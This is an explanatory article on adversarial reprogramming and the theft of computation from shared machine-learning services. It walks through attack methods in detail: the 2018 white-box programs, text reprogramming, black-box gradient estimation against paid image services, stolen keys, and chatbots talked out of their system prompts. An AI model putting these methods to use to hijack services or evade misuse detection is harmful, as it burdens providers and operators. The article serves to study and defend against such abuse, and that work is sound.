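# Theft of computing resources by adversarial reprogramming, and how machine-learning providers detect misuse of shared services

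## What it means to steal computation from a shared model

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples. Large models need costly hardware, so most people use one that a company runs on its own machines and offers over a network, free or for a fee. Anyone with access can try to make the model do work the company never meant to offer, or have their use billed to a stranger. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, made image-recognition models count squares by altering only the input images. They warned that such methods might permit "theft of computational resources from public facing services" and turn AI assistants "into spies or spam bots". Since then, researchers have demonstrated attacks in the laboratory, customers have used shop chatbots to write code for free, and people have run up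 large bills with stolen access keys. The word "theft" may not fit all of these cases.

### Who runs the model and who pays

The provider is the company that runs the model. A query is one input a user sends, together with the output that comes back. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this arrangement machine learning as a service.

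Classifiers and language models both come up repeatedly in this subject. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks a label for it from a fixed list. The classifiers that Elsayed and colleagues attacked had 1,000 labels. A classifier does about the same amount of work for every picture. A language model takes in text and produces text one token at a time, a token being roughly a short word or part of one. Its work grows with the length of the exchange, and providers usually charge for both input and output tokens.

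Many people use a model through another business's product. A shop, for example, can rent a language model, write instructions that confine it to orders and returns (a system prompt), and put the chatbot on its website. The shop is the operator, meaning the business that builds a product on a provider's model and pays for its use. Its customers use the chatbot for free. Suppose the provider charges $10 per million tokens. A question about a late parcel might take 1,000 tokens, including the shop's instructions, and cost the shop one cent. A customer who instead gets the chatbot to write and debug a program over a long conversation might use 50,000 tokens, which would cost the shop 50 cents. Both amounts are small, but the shop's monthly bill depends on what all its visitors ask the chatbot to do.

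An attacker's knowledge of a model limits what they can do to it. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters, the internal numbers set by training, and can calculate how small changes to an input shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use, which is normally all a shared service exposes. The 2018 experiment relied on white-box access, so it did not by itself show that anyone could reprogram a commercial service. Isaac and Reno (2023), in *AI Product Security*, a primer for software developers, note that later researchers achieved reprogramming with black-box access.

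### Parasitic computing

The idea of getting work out of someone else's machine through its normal public interface is older than these services. In 2001 Albert-László Barabási, Vincent Freeh, Hawoong Jeong and Jay Brockman of the University of Notre Dame described what they called parasitic computing. Scientific American reported at the time, in *'Parasitic Computing' Can Use Your PC When You're Not Looking*, that the method uses routine traffic between web servers to solve pieces of a large problem without the owners' knowledge. In *Computing with the TCP checksum*, Freeh calls the computer that extracts the work the parasite and the one that supplies it the host.

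Their method used the error check in TCP, the protocol that most web traffic relies on. The sender cuts each message into 16-bit words, adds them up, flips every bit of the total and puts the result, the checksum, in the message's header. The receiver then adds up the words together with the checksum. If the message arrived intact, the total is sixteen ones. If the total is anything else, the receiver treats the message as damaged and silently drops it.

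As a test problem, the researchers used a logical formula with sixteen true-or-false variables arranged in eight pairs. Some pairs required exactly one variable to be true, and the others required both to be true. The researchers wrote each variable as two bits, 00 for false and 01 for true, and laid out the message so that the receiver's ordinary addition would sum the two variables in every pair. A pair adds up to 01 if one variable is true and 10 if both are. The formula alone therefore determines the total that a correct solution must produce, so the researchers could put the matching checksum in the header before they knew any solution. They then needed one message for each possible assignment of true and false, or 2^16 = 65,536 messages.

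The hosts, which were web servers in North America, Europe and Asia, checked the sum for each assignment and discarded any assignment that gave the wrong one. A correct assignment passed the check and reached the web software as a meaningless request, which drew an error reply of the "page not found" sort, so any reply meant a solution. Some correct answers were lost on the way, at rates from about 1 in 100 down to less than 1 in 17,000, depending on the host.

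Parasitic computing was not a practical way to get free computation. The host computer did only a few additions and a comparison for each message, while sending and receiving the message took hundreds of machine cycles, so the computer sending it would have done less work by adding the numbers itself. The researchers acknowledged this and said a practical version would have to export far more computation per message. A large neural network makes that possible because it does so much computation for each input. Elsayed and colleagues point out that once an attacker has prepared the pattern that reprograms a classifier, the attacker only has to add it to each image and translate the label that comes back, while the target network does nearly all the computing. With a language model, the attacker may not need to prepare anything, since a request in plain words is often enough.

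Two other features of the 2001 experiment also apply to shared models. The parasite used only the parts of the servers that their owners had opened to the public, so nobody broke in. The owners could not have blocked it without switching off the error check, which would have cut them off from the rest of the internet.

Security researchers use the related term "weird machine" for cases in which carefully built inputs make a program carry out computations its designers never planned. Elsayed and colleagues liken reprogrammed neural networks to weird machines, except that the attacker can use only the network and has no access to the computer it runs on.

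### Three routes to unauthorised use

People get unpaid or unpermitted work out of a shared model by way of the input, the account or the credential.

On the input route, the user is allowed to send queries but uses them to make the model do a different task. This requires an engineered pattern for a classifier, but a sentence may be enough for a language model because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, it receives instructions and data through the same channel. The shop's rule about orders and returns and the customer's request for a computer program both reach the model as text, and the model may or may not follow the rule. An off-purpose request, meaning one outside the task for which the operator deployed the service, need not involve a trick or cause harm.

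An attacker who takes the account route lies about who is sending the queries but doesn't alter the queries themselves, so each one may look ordinary. If a provider gives each new customer a free allowance, one person who signs up fifty times gets fifty allowances. A banned customer can also return by giving false details.

One way to steal computation is to use someone else's credentials. Providers issue keys, which are strings of characters that software sends to identify the account to charge, so anyone who holds a key can run up the bill on that account. Security firms call this LLMjacking when the stolen access is used to run language models.

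The distinction between input abuse, multiple sign-ups and stolen keys matters mostly for detection. Input abuse, if it is detectable at all, shows in the content of queries or in patterns across them. Multiple sign-ups show in details the accounts share, such as a payment card or a device. A stolen key shows as a change in the behaviour of a previously unremarkable account. A method built to detect one of these can miss the others, and an attacker can combine them, for instance by spreading off-purpose requests over many false accounts so that no single account stands out.

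### Four questions to ask of each case

It helps to ask who pays for the computation, what the provider or operator had permitted the user to do, what task the model performed, and who is harmed, because the route alone does not determine how bad the conduct is or what to call it.

Elsayed and colleagues imagine an attacker who makes the classifier behind an online photo service solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, in order to open accounts for sending spam. Suppose the service is free and exists to tag holiday pictures. Whether the attacker has stolen computation depends on small details of the example.

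| Case | Who pays | What the user may do | Task | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free service, captchas | Provider | Tag personal photos | Reading captchas for spam accounts | Sites that rely on captchas; the provider slightly |
| Paid service, captchas | The user, at full price | Send any image, except captchas | The same | Sites that rely on captchas |
| Free service, private paperwork | Provider | Tag personal photos | Sorting the user's own scanned digits | The provider, by a trivial sum |
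| Paid service, stolen key | The key's owner | Nothing | Tagging holiday photos | The key's owner |

"Theft" best describes the use of a stolen key, even though the task is the one the service exists for. The user who pays full price to read captchas takes no computation but breaches the terms of service. This is arguably more harmful than using the stolen key, since the spam reaches people who have no dealings with the photo service. The person sorting digits on the free service uses computation for a purpose the provider did not offer it for, but few people would call that theft unless the volume were large.

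One can object that computation is never really stolen, since the machines are still there afterwards. This objection has some force when the hardware would otherwise have stood idle and the provider loses only a little electricity. It has much less when capacity is scarce and a paying customer has to wait, and almost none when an operator pays by the token and is billed for the extra use. Who pays therefore depends on the contract as well as on the attack.

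"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" (2018) describes computational theft as the most direct of the possible abuses. It also identifies a "major danger" beyond theft, which is the use of a provider's machines for tasks that violate the provider's code of ethics. A provider worried about such tasks will want to know what the model was used for, even if the customer paid.

### How security catalogues file the problem

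Security teams use shared lists of risks and attack techniques, but the current lists divide this subject into categories that don't quite match the three routes.

OWASP, an open community of security specialists, maintains a list of ten leading risks to language-model applications. One entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one run of the model. One example is denial of wallet, in which an attacker sends a high volume of operations to a pay-per-use service until the costs become unsustainable. The entry also covers copying a model through its answers. The recommended defences include limits on input size, caps on requests from one source, and monitoring for unusual consumption. Nearly all of the entry concerns quantity, so a customer who asks a shop's chatbot for one short program would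 go unnoticed.

Unbounded consumption has since risen from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's 2026 edition (OWASP, 2026), the largest climb on the list according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a comparison of the two editions by the security-testing firm Citadelo (2026). OWASP tested its experts' judgment against thousands of real incidents for the new edition, but incident data carried a quarter of the weight and the community's vote the rest, so the ranking is still largely a matter of opinion. Citadelo attributes the rise to newer models, which do more computing per request, and to agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps and can turn one request into a series of operations. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to cost, and the advice has shifted towards controls that count tokens and hard caps on spending.

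MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, sorts such misuse by motive. In ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *Cost Harvesting* describes an adversary who drives up a victim's use to hurt the victim financially. The entry distinguishes this from resource hijacking, where the adversary wants the computing for their own ends. The shop customer with a program to write belongs under hijacking, if anywhere, because the shop's loss is a by-product. *Resource Hijacking* (2024), in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attacks on computer systems generally, files LLMjacking under compromised cloud services, next to the hijacking of email accounts to send spam. It warns that preventive controls do not easily stop this kind of attack because it abuses intended features of the system. The Notre Dame group had said much the same of their checksums. To detect the attack,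 MITRE suggests looking for heavy use from unauthorised regions or under anomalous identities.

NIST's catalogue sorts attacks by the property of the system that the attacker violates. Energy-latency attacks make a model slow or costly to run, and a person with ordinary query access can mount them. They count as availability attacks because other users lose timely service. Misuse enablement, a category for generative models, means deliberately getting round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Vassilev and colleagues count system prompts among those restrictions, so a customer who talks a shop's chatbot out of its instructions would qualify, but one who asks for a program and gets it because no instruction forbids it would not, even though the shop's bill is the same. Stolen keys mostly fall outside the document, which leaves attacks on the hosting platform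 to conventional cybersecurity.

Adversarial reprogramming has no entry in NIST's index. The nearest heading is probably integrity violation, which covers forcing a system to fail at its intended objectives and serve the attacker's instead. The fit is awkward because only the attacker receives the wrong label, and that is the result the attacker wanted. Isaac and Reno list reprogramming separately, as one of four attacks specific to AI, alongside corrupting the training data, fooling the model and extracting its secrets. They suggest protecting access to the model and its parameters, updating it regularly, and watching for unusual behaviour in use.

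## Image classifiers reprogrammed to count squares, 2018

Elsayed and colleagues took six publicly available image classifiers that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They got the networks to count squares, read handwritten digits and sort small colour pictures into ten kinds. They called the method adversarial reprogramming, released it in 2018 and published it in 2019 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

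In the counting task, each picture measures 36 by 36 pixels and contains one to ten white squares, placed at random on a four-by-four grid. The classifiers take images of 299 by 299 pixels and have no labels for numbers.

### How to build the program

Write f for the function that the classifier computes, from a photograph to a label, and g for the function that the attacker wants, from a picture of squares to a count. The attacker needs a conversion at each end. The input map h_f turns a small picture into an image that the classifier accepts, and the output map h_g translates the label that comes back. Together they should satisfy

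h_g(f(h_f(x))) = g(x)

for every small picture x. In earlier targeted attacks on classifiers, the attacker chose a wrong label in advance and altered an image until the network returned it. In reprogramming, the attacker doesn't know the right answer for a new picture and uses the network to find it.

In the experiment, h_f places the small picture in the middle of a full-size image and fills the area around it with a coloured pattern, the adversarial program, which is the same for every picture. The output map is a fixed table that pairs the counts from one to ten with the first ten labels on ImageNet's list, in order, so "tench" means one square, "goldfish" means two, and "ostrich" means ten. The labels are unrelated to the counts, and any other ten could have been used.

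The program is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

Here W is an array with one adjustable number for each pixel and colour channel, or 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers. M is a mask of the same size that holds 0 where the small picture goes and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask sets the centre to 0. The function tanh maps every value to between −1 and 1, the range of pixel values that the classifiers accept. The attacker sends the image X_adv = X + P, where X is the small picture padded with zeros to full size and P is the pattern. The mask only makes the illustrations clearer, and the method also works if the pattern overlaps the small picture.

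To find W, the attacker trains it on examples, much as one would train a network, except that the adjustable numbers sit in the image. The quantity to minimise is

−log Pr(h_g(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

where y is the correct count and h_g(y) stands for the ImageNet label paired with it. The first term measures how little probability the classifier gives to the right label. If a picture with four squares gets a probability of 0.5 for "tiger shark", the term is about 0.69, and at a probability of 0.99 it falls to about 0.01. The second term penalises large values in W, with a weight λ that the attacker sets, to keep the program from fitting accidents of the training pictures. At each step, the attacker works out how a small change in every pixel of the frame would alter the loss on a batch of pictures, and shifts W accordingly. That calculation runs backwards through the whole network and needs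 its parameters, so the attack is a white-box one.

### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

A linear model multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose it receives a small picture x and a program θ side by side. Its score for a given label is then

v_x · x + v_θ · θ

where v_x and v_θ are the weights on the two parts. The program affects only the term v_θ · θ, which is the same for every picture. By adjusting θ, an attacker can raise the score for "ostrich", but it rises by the same amount for a picture with two squares as for a picture with ten. The way the score depends on the squares themselves stays as it was. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that reprogramming requires a model in which the picture and the program interact.

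Deep networks meet this condition because their units are nonlinear. A common kind of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit deep enough in the network receives signals from both the squares and the frame. If the squares contribute between 0 and 3 to its sum and the frame contributes −5, the unit outputs zero for every picture. If the frame contributes nothing, the unit still responds to the squares. A well-chosen frame can therefore switch parts of the network off and leave others on, and these effects compound from layer to layer.

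Adding a pattern to the input has the same effect as changing the biases in the network's first layer, which are the constants that each unit adds to its sum. It is surprising that such a shallow change can give a network a new task, but Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier findings that make it less surprising. One is that networks can learn common tasks well even when training can adjust their parameters in only a few directions.

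### Results on six networks

The table gives the accuracy of each reprogrammed network in per cent. The digits come from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals, and the colour pictures from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include animals and vehicles. Guessing would score about 10% on either. For the last column, the researchers repeated the digit task on untrained networks with random weights.

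| Network | Counting | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.5 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 66.8 | 18.6 |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.4 | 67.2 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.3 | 62.1 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 17.6 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 95.0 | 58.6 | 93.3 |

The counting scores are the highest and probably the least informative. One to ten squares can be arranged on a grid of sixteen places in only 58,650 ways, and the training for Inception V3 used about 20 million pictures, so few of the arrangements in the test can have been new. A few lines of ordinary code could also count the squares, since each one changes the total brightness of the picture by the same amount.

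The digit results are better evidence because the researchers tested on digits held out of training. Accuracy was almost the same on the training and test digits, so the program had not simply memorised its examples. In the published version, they also scrambled the digits' pixels, which removed any likeness to a photograph, and the networks still reached about 97%. CIFAR-10 was harder, with scores close to those expected from a plain, fully connected network trained for the task.

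Adversarial training, one of the most common defences against manipulated images, did not help. It adds such images to the training data so that the network learns to label them correctly. An Inception V3 network trained this way still read digits with 97.5% accuracy when reprogrammed. The researchers thought this was probably because the defence prepares a network for small changes that cause a particular mistake, whereas an adversarial program can be as large and visible as the attacker likes. They also found that an attacker could make programs hard to see, for example by shrinking them, fading them or hiding them in an ordinary photograph.

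### When reprogramming works and when it fails

Because reprogramming worked poorly on untrained networks, Elsayed and colleagues suspected that a program reuses features the network has already learned, such as detectors for edges and textures. They also mentioned another possible explanation, that the random weights were badly scaled.

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, found that scaling accounted for much of the failure on untrained networks. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale signals using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has only default values, which leave the signals unchanged. Englert and Lazić ran one batch of 50 random-noise images through each untrained network so that these layers could record averages, then froze the network. They also blended the digit with the program across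 the whole image, giving the digit a weight of about 4.6%. On six architectures, the untrained networks then classified digits with accuracies between 72.0% and 91.8%. The 152-layer ResNet, which had been at chance level in 2018, reached 72.0%, and the 101-layer version rose from 17.6% to 90.9%. Training on photographs helps, but reprogramming can evidently work on networks with random weights, at least for a task as easy as classifying digits.

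They also proved a version of this for a two-layer network with random weights and a two-class task. Their proof constructs the program explicitly. It divides the hidden units into those that push the output towards the right answer and those that push it away, then looks for an input pattern that adds nothing to the helpful units and a large negative number to the unhelpful ones, which mostly silences them. This gives one equation per unit, and a solution exists as long as there are no more units than input values. If the inputs are large enough and the task is not too hard, the expected accuracy comes as close to 100% as one likes.

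Training can also make a network harder to reprogram. Englert and Lazić showed that long training on data with two very cleanly separated classes drives every hidden unit towards one of two directions or towards zero, which leaves almost no variety among the units for a program to exploit. However the attacker assigns the two labels in advance, there are tasks on which no program does better than guessing. They proved this for small idealised networks and left open whether long training has the same effect in practice.

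In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021), Zheng, Feng and colleagues reprogrammed a network that reads handwritten Chinese digits to read Arabic ones. It got only 19.1% right, although they had expected the similarity between the tasks to make reprogramming easy. AlexNet, an older and larger design, reached 90.1% on the same Arabic digits when it had been trained on ImageNet and 21.8% when it had been trained on the Chinese digits. After testing fourteen combinations of network, original task and new task, they concluded that similarity between the tasks made no practical difference. Reprogramming worked best when a large network trained on large and varied data was given a simple task.

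Zheng and colleagues base their explanation on gradients. For a single picture, the gradient shows how the loss would change if each pixel of the frame became slightly brighter. Because the same program must work for all pictures, its effect depends on the average gradient, g. If brightening a pixel lowers the loss for a 3 and raises it equally for a 7, the two effects cancel and changing that pixel doesn't help. Zheng and colleagues approximate the loss as a linear function of the program. Under this approximation, the best program pushes every pixel to its limit in the direction that lowers the average loss, which falls by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g. To measure how much the gradients of individual pictures agree, they divide ‖g‖₁ by the average of the same sum for each picture's gradient. The result, r, is 0 if the gradients cancel completely and 1 if none of them cancel.

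Accuracy correlated very closely with r (0.98) when the researchers computed r after finding the program, but there was no significant correlation when they computed it beforehand. Englert and Lazić object that the 0.98 correlation is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. The objection seems right, and it matters for defence because a provider would want to know which models are vulnerable to reprogramming before an attacker has written a program for them. The size of the frame had a smaller effect. For EfficientNet, a more recent network than AlexNet, accuracy on digits rose from 70.6% to 90.6% as Zheng and colleagues widened the area available to the program from 64 to 224 pixels.

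In *Model Reprogramming Demystified* (2025), Chung, Fan and colleagues consider earlier theories of reprogramming too restricted or too approximate. They use the neural tangent kernel, a description of very wide networks that measures how similarly the outputs for each pair of examples respond to small changes in the network's adjustable numbers. Their guarantee of low error fails if the kernel matrix has a very small eigenvalue, which means that some combination of the examples' outputs hardly responds to any such change. They link these eigenvalues to those of the original model, which would explain why better models tend to be easier to repurpose. The argument assumes that real networks behave like the idealised wide ones.

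Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, study the two maps rather than the network, for services that return only a label. They show that even with unlimited examples, reprogramming can fall short of the best possible accuracy for two reasons. The network may give the same label to inputs that the new task needs to distinguish, and no translation table can then recover the difference. Or the labels may contain the necessary information, but the attacker's table is too rigid to use it.

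In one experiment, Ye and colleagues took networks that read upright digits and used them to tell odd digits from even ones when the digits lay on their side. They could change the input only by rotating the image in multiples of 90 degrees. When they also allowed any pairing of the ten digit labels with "odd" and "even", the error fell below 1% after 50 examples. When they restricted either the rotation or the label pairing, the error stayed above 33% even after 3,200 examples. Untrained networks stayed near chance. This need not conflict with Englert and Lazić's results, because they could adjust some 150,000 numbers in the image, while Ye and colleagues could choose from only four rotations. An attacker with less control over the input depends more on the network itself.

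### Text classifiers

The 2018 method doesn't carry over directly to text because there is no way to add a faint pattern to a word. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) replaced the pattern with a learned substitution table. For each word or character in the attacker's text, the program picks a word or character from the victim model's vocabulary, based on a window of five positions around the original. The attack worked much less well with a window of one, which amounts to a simple cipher.

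One of the victim models sorts questions into six types, such as those about people or places. The researchers reprogrammed it to predict the origin of surnames. The program turned "Murphy" into "world live exp city What university All is off", the classifier labelled this as a question about a location, and the output map converted "location" to "Scottish". The text is gibberish to a reader, but words like "city" steer the classifier to the label the attacker needs. The same program wrongly labelled the Polish name "Maly" as Scottish.

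Neekhara and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of network and task. With white-box access, accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 99.7%. With black-box access, they trained programs by trial and error, using a reward of +1 when the victim network's label was right and −1 when it was wrong. This took careful tuning and gave accuracies between 68.6% and 95.0%. The attacker still had to know the victim network's vocabulary. The white-box attack was always less accurate on untrained networks than on trained ones, though in two cases the difference was less than three percentage points.

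They then asked whether an attacker would gain anything, since stealing computing power is pointless if a model that needs little of it does the task just as well. To represent such a model, they trained a single-layer network with the same five-position window. The table compares its results with the best result of each attack and the best result from the ordinary networks they trained directly on each task.

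| Task | One-layer network | Best black-box attack | Best white-box attack | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname origin | 71.5 | 93.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Question type | 83.8 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 98.3 |
| Sentiment of Arabic tweets | 74.8 | 84.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

The attacks clearly beat the one-layer network, so they draw on what the victim model has learned. But the best ordinary network did slightly better than the attacks on every task. An attacker needs labelled examples to train an adversarial program, and could use them to train an ordinary network instead. The training sets here held between 1,600 and 4,361 examples, so this would not have taken much work.

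### Who bears the cost

Whether reprogramming amounts to theft of computation depends on how the work is divided between training a program and using it. Elsayed and colleagues trained their programs for 60,000 to 300,000 steps on four to eight graphics processors. The digit program used 400 images per step, for a total of 24 million images, or 400 passes through the training set. Each image required a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The attacker supplies all of this computation, running it on a private copy of the model.

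After that, the victim's machines do nearly all the work. If a backward pass takes about as much computing as a forward pass, preparing the digit program was equivalent to running 48 million classifications. The attacker would have to request more classifications than that before the victim's machines had done more work than the preparation required.

Later experiments lowered this threshold considerably. Zheng and colleagues used 5,000 digits and 100 passes, or half a million pictures in total, and still got just over 90% accuracy from two ImageNet networks. Englert and Lazić needed 30 to 90 minutes per program on a desktop computer with two graphics cards, and a patient attacker could steal enough computing time to make up for that.

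An attacker seems to have little reason to steal computing for tasks like these. With white-box access, they already have the network and could run it themselves, so using the service would save them only hardware and electricity. Small networks have read MNIST digits with about 99% accuracy since the 1990s, using a tiny fraction of the computing that an ImageNet classifier needs. The theft would make economic sense if the new task were too hard for a small model, but in 2018 reprogrammed classifiers reached only 58.6% to 69.1% accuracy even on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues also found that reprogramming suits simple tasks.

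### What the researchers warned of

The researchers ran all their experiments on their own machines, and the warnings in the 2018 paper go well beyond what they tested. The most concrete warning is that a photo service could be made to solve captchas. Reading digits is a step towards this, but MNIST digits are clean and centred, while captchas are deliberately distorted. The researchers did not attack a captcha or a hosted service. The paper has one sentence on tasks that would violate a provider's code of ethics, and it gives no example.

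Elsayed and colleagues also warned about recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. Some of these networks can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker would only need inputs that trigger a few simple operations, such as adding one to a counter, subtracting one, and moving the network's attention when the counter reaches zero. The attacker could then chain these operations to run arbitrary programs, and the paper mentions cryptocurrency mining as a possible use. Elsayed and colleagues had not found such inputs and described this as a direction for research. Neekhara and colleagues later reprogrammed recurrent networks, but only to perform other classification tasks.

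The researchers mention turning assistants into "spies or spam bots" in one clause of the introduction. In the discussion at the end of the paper, they briefly describe how someone might reprogram a phone by exposing it to a specially made image or sound file. They argue that the harm would grow as assistants gain access to email, calendars, social media accounts and credit cards. They did not test this on any assistant, and others who later hijacked assistants used ordinary text.

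Researchers have since used reprogramming mostly to adapt models for legitimate purposes. The survey *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) groups it with prompt tuning, which adds learned values to a model's input or inner layers, and with putting instructions and examples in a prompt. All of these leave the model unchanged and alter what goes into it. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026), on adapting commercial models that customers can only query, still describes the program as tanh(W ⊙ M). A customer who pays to adapt a model and an attacker who wants free computation may therefore send the same kind of image, so a provider who detects the pattern still has to find out whether the sender had permission.

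## Paid image services reprogrammed for medical tasks, 2020

The 2018 attack on image classifiers needed the network's internal parameters, which companies that sell access to a model do not reveal. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, instead estimated the missing information from the model's outputs. They tested the method on two commercial image services, Clarifai and Microsoft Custom Vision, using them to classify brain scans and retinal photographs for roughly $20 to $32 a task.

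The researchers, from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan and IBM Research, paid for their queries and were not trying to steal anything. They wanted a cheap form of transfer learning, which means reusing a model trained on plentiful data for a task with little data. Medical imaging is a typical case because trained clinicians have to label the images. They called the method black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR).

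### Estimating a gradient from answers alone

As in the 2018 experiments, the attacker trains W, the numbers that determine the coloured frame around every picture. Without the network's parameters, the attacker cannot calculate how each number affects the loss and has to change the numbers and see how the loss changes. BAR needs the service to return confidence scores as well as a label, since the attacker computes the loss from the scores.

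Suppose the loss is 0.700 with the current frame. The attacker shifts W by 0.01 in a random direction, sends the picture again and gets a loss of 0.698. The loss falls by 0.2 per unit in that direction, so W should move that way. If the loss had risen, W should move the opposite way. A single direction reveals very little about a frame with many thousands of adjustable numbers, so the attacker tries q directions and averages the results:

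ḡ = (1/q) Σ d · [f(W + βU_j) − f(W)] / β · U_j, summed over j = 1, …, q

Here f is the loss, U_j is a random direction of length 1, β is the size of the shift (0.01) and d is the number of values in W. The formula multiplies by d because a random direction recovers, on average, only 1/d of the true gradient. The attacker subtracts a small multiple of ḡ from W and repeats with the next batch of pictures.

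Each picture therefore needs q + 1 queries per adjustment, one with the current frame and one with each of the q altered frames. Tsai and colleagues used batches of 20 pictures, so with q = 10 a single adjustment took 220 queries. A larger q gives a better estimate but costs more. It also requires sending the same picture more times with slightly different frames, a kind of repetition that later detectors check for.

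They also changed how the attacker reads the answers. In 2018 each answer to the new task had one label. In BAR several labels can share an answer, and the attacker averages their confidence scores. If "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" all stand for autism, the score for autism is

h_autism = (F_tench + F_goldfish + F_hammerhead) / 3

where F is the confidence that the model gives to each label. The attacker can assign labels at random, or can first send the pictures with an untrained frame and see which labels come up most often for each class. On openly available networks, matching by frequency raised accuracy by about three to five percentage points. It takes extra queries, though, so the researchers assigned labels at random on the paid services.

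### The commercial tests

Clarifai's moderation service sorts pictures into "gore", "drugs", "explicit nudity", "suggestive nudity" and "safe". A simpler Clarifai service only separates pictures that are safe for work from those that are not. Microsoft Custom Vision instead trains a classifier on each customer's own labelled pictures. Tsai and colleagues used it to train a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, then reprogrammed their own classifier while treating it as a black box.

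The autism task used brain scans of 503 autistic people and 531 others from ABIDE, a public research database. Each picture was a 200 by 200 grid showing the correlation in activity between each pair of brain regions. The retina task was to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on a scale from 0 to 4. The moderation service has five labels, so each label, such as "gore" or "drugs", had to stand for a grade.

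| Service and original task | New task | q | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, safe for work or not | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.70 | $23.20 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Autism | 15 | 11,900 | 65.14 | $13.52 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.32 | $23.04 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Retina | 15 | 15,200 | 71.03 | $18.24 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Retina | 25 | 26,400 | 72.75 | $31.68 |
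| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.15 | $3.72 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 5 | 5,580 | 62.34 | $11.16 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.80 | $20.46 |

The paper is inconsistent about the last result, giving 67.80% in its table and 69.15% in its text.

With q = 10, each of the 930 training images needed 11 queries, so training on Microsoft's service took 930 × 11 = 10,230 queries and cost $20.46 at $2 per thousand. The same calculation matches the costs of the two smaller runs, so the training went through the images only once. At 220 queries per adjustment, the researchers changed the frame about 47 times, whereas the 2018 programs took at least 60,000 steps. The $20.46 excludes the cost of training the traffic-sign classifier and of querying the 104 test images.

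Clarifai's bills for the retina task work out to $1.20 per thousand queries. Its bills for the autism task are consistent with $1.20 per thousand for the first 10,000 queries and $0.80 per thousand after that. The larger retina run used 26,400 queries, which at 26 per image would cover only about 1,015 of the 1,500 available training images. Tsai and colleagues report that reprogramming the two services for the autism task cost less than $24. This is true of each service separately, but the two best runs cost $43.50 together.

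### How good the results were

Tsai and colleagues ran the same tasks on ResNet-50, a free image network, which gives several baselines. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on the new pictures.

| Method | Autism (%) | Retina (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 51.55 | 73.44 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 52.88 | 76.63 |
| ResNet-50, reprogrammed with BAR | 70.33 | 79.33 |
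| ResNet-50, reprogrammed with white-box access | 72.99 | 80.48 |
| Best Clarifai result | 67.32 | 72.75 |
| Best Microsoft result | 67.80 | not tested |

On the autism task, the reprogrammed paid services did much better than training from scratch or fine-tuning, with about the same number of training images. But those baselines are weak, because a network as large as ResNet-50 has little chance of learning from 930 examples, and always answering "not autistic" would score 51.4%. The researchers also re-ran two published autism classifiers without some of their usual refinements and got 65.4% and 69.4%.

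Simpler methods do about as well. Dong, Batalle and Deprez (2025), in *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared five kinds of model on 870 people from the same database. A support vector machine, a standard method that needs no neural network, reached 70.1%, and the five models did not differ significantly. The commercial tests had only 104 test cases, so their accuracy is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, too much to distinguish them from the support vector machine. *Multi-Site Classification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Using Spatially Constrained ICA* (2025) reports 83.23% with a support vector machine and lists other studies with results as low as 58.7%. Dong and colleagues suggest that such gaps come more from differences in participants, data and testing than from the models.

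The retina result is harder to judge. Clarifai's 72.75% is slightly below what ResNet-50 achieved from scratch, but ResNet-50 had 3,000 training images, twice as many as the researchers set aside for the Clarifai test. Two other networks trained from scratch on the 3,000 images scored 72.10% and 67.22%. The mix of healthy and diseased eyes is a bigger problem. *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification* (Abidalkareem, Ibrahim and Zhuang, 2026) reports that 73.5% of the labelled images in this collection show no disease. If the 2020 sample had a similar mix, answering "no disease" every time would have been more accurate than the reprogrammed service, so accuracy alone can't show whether the service detected any disease.

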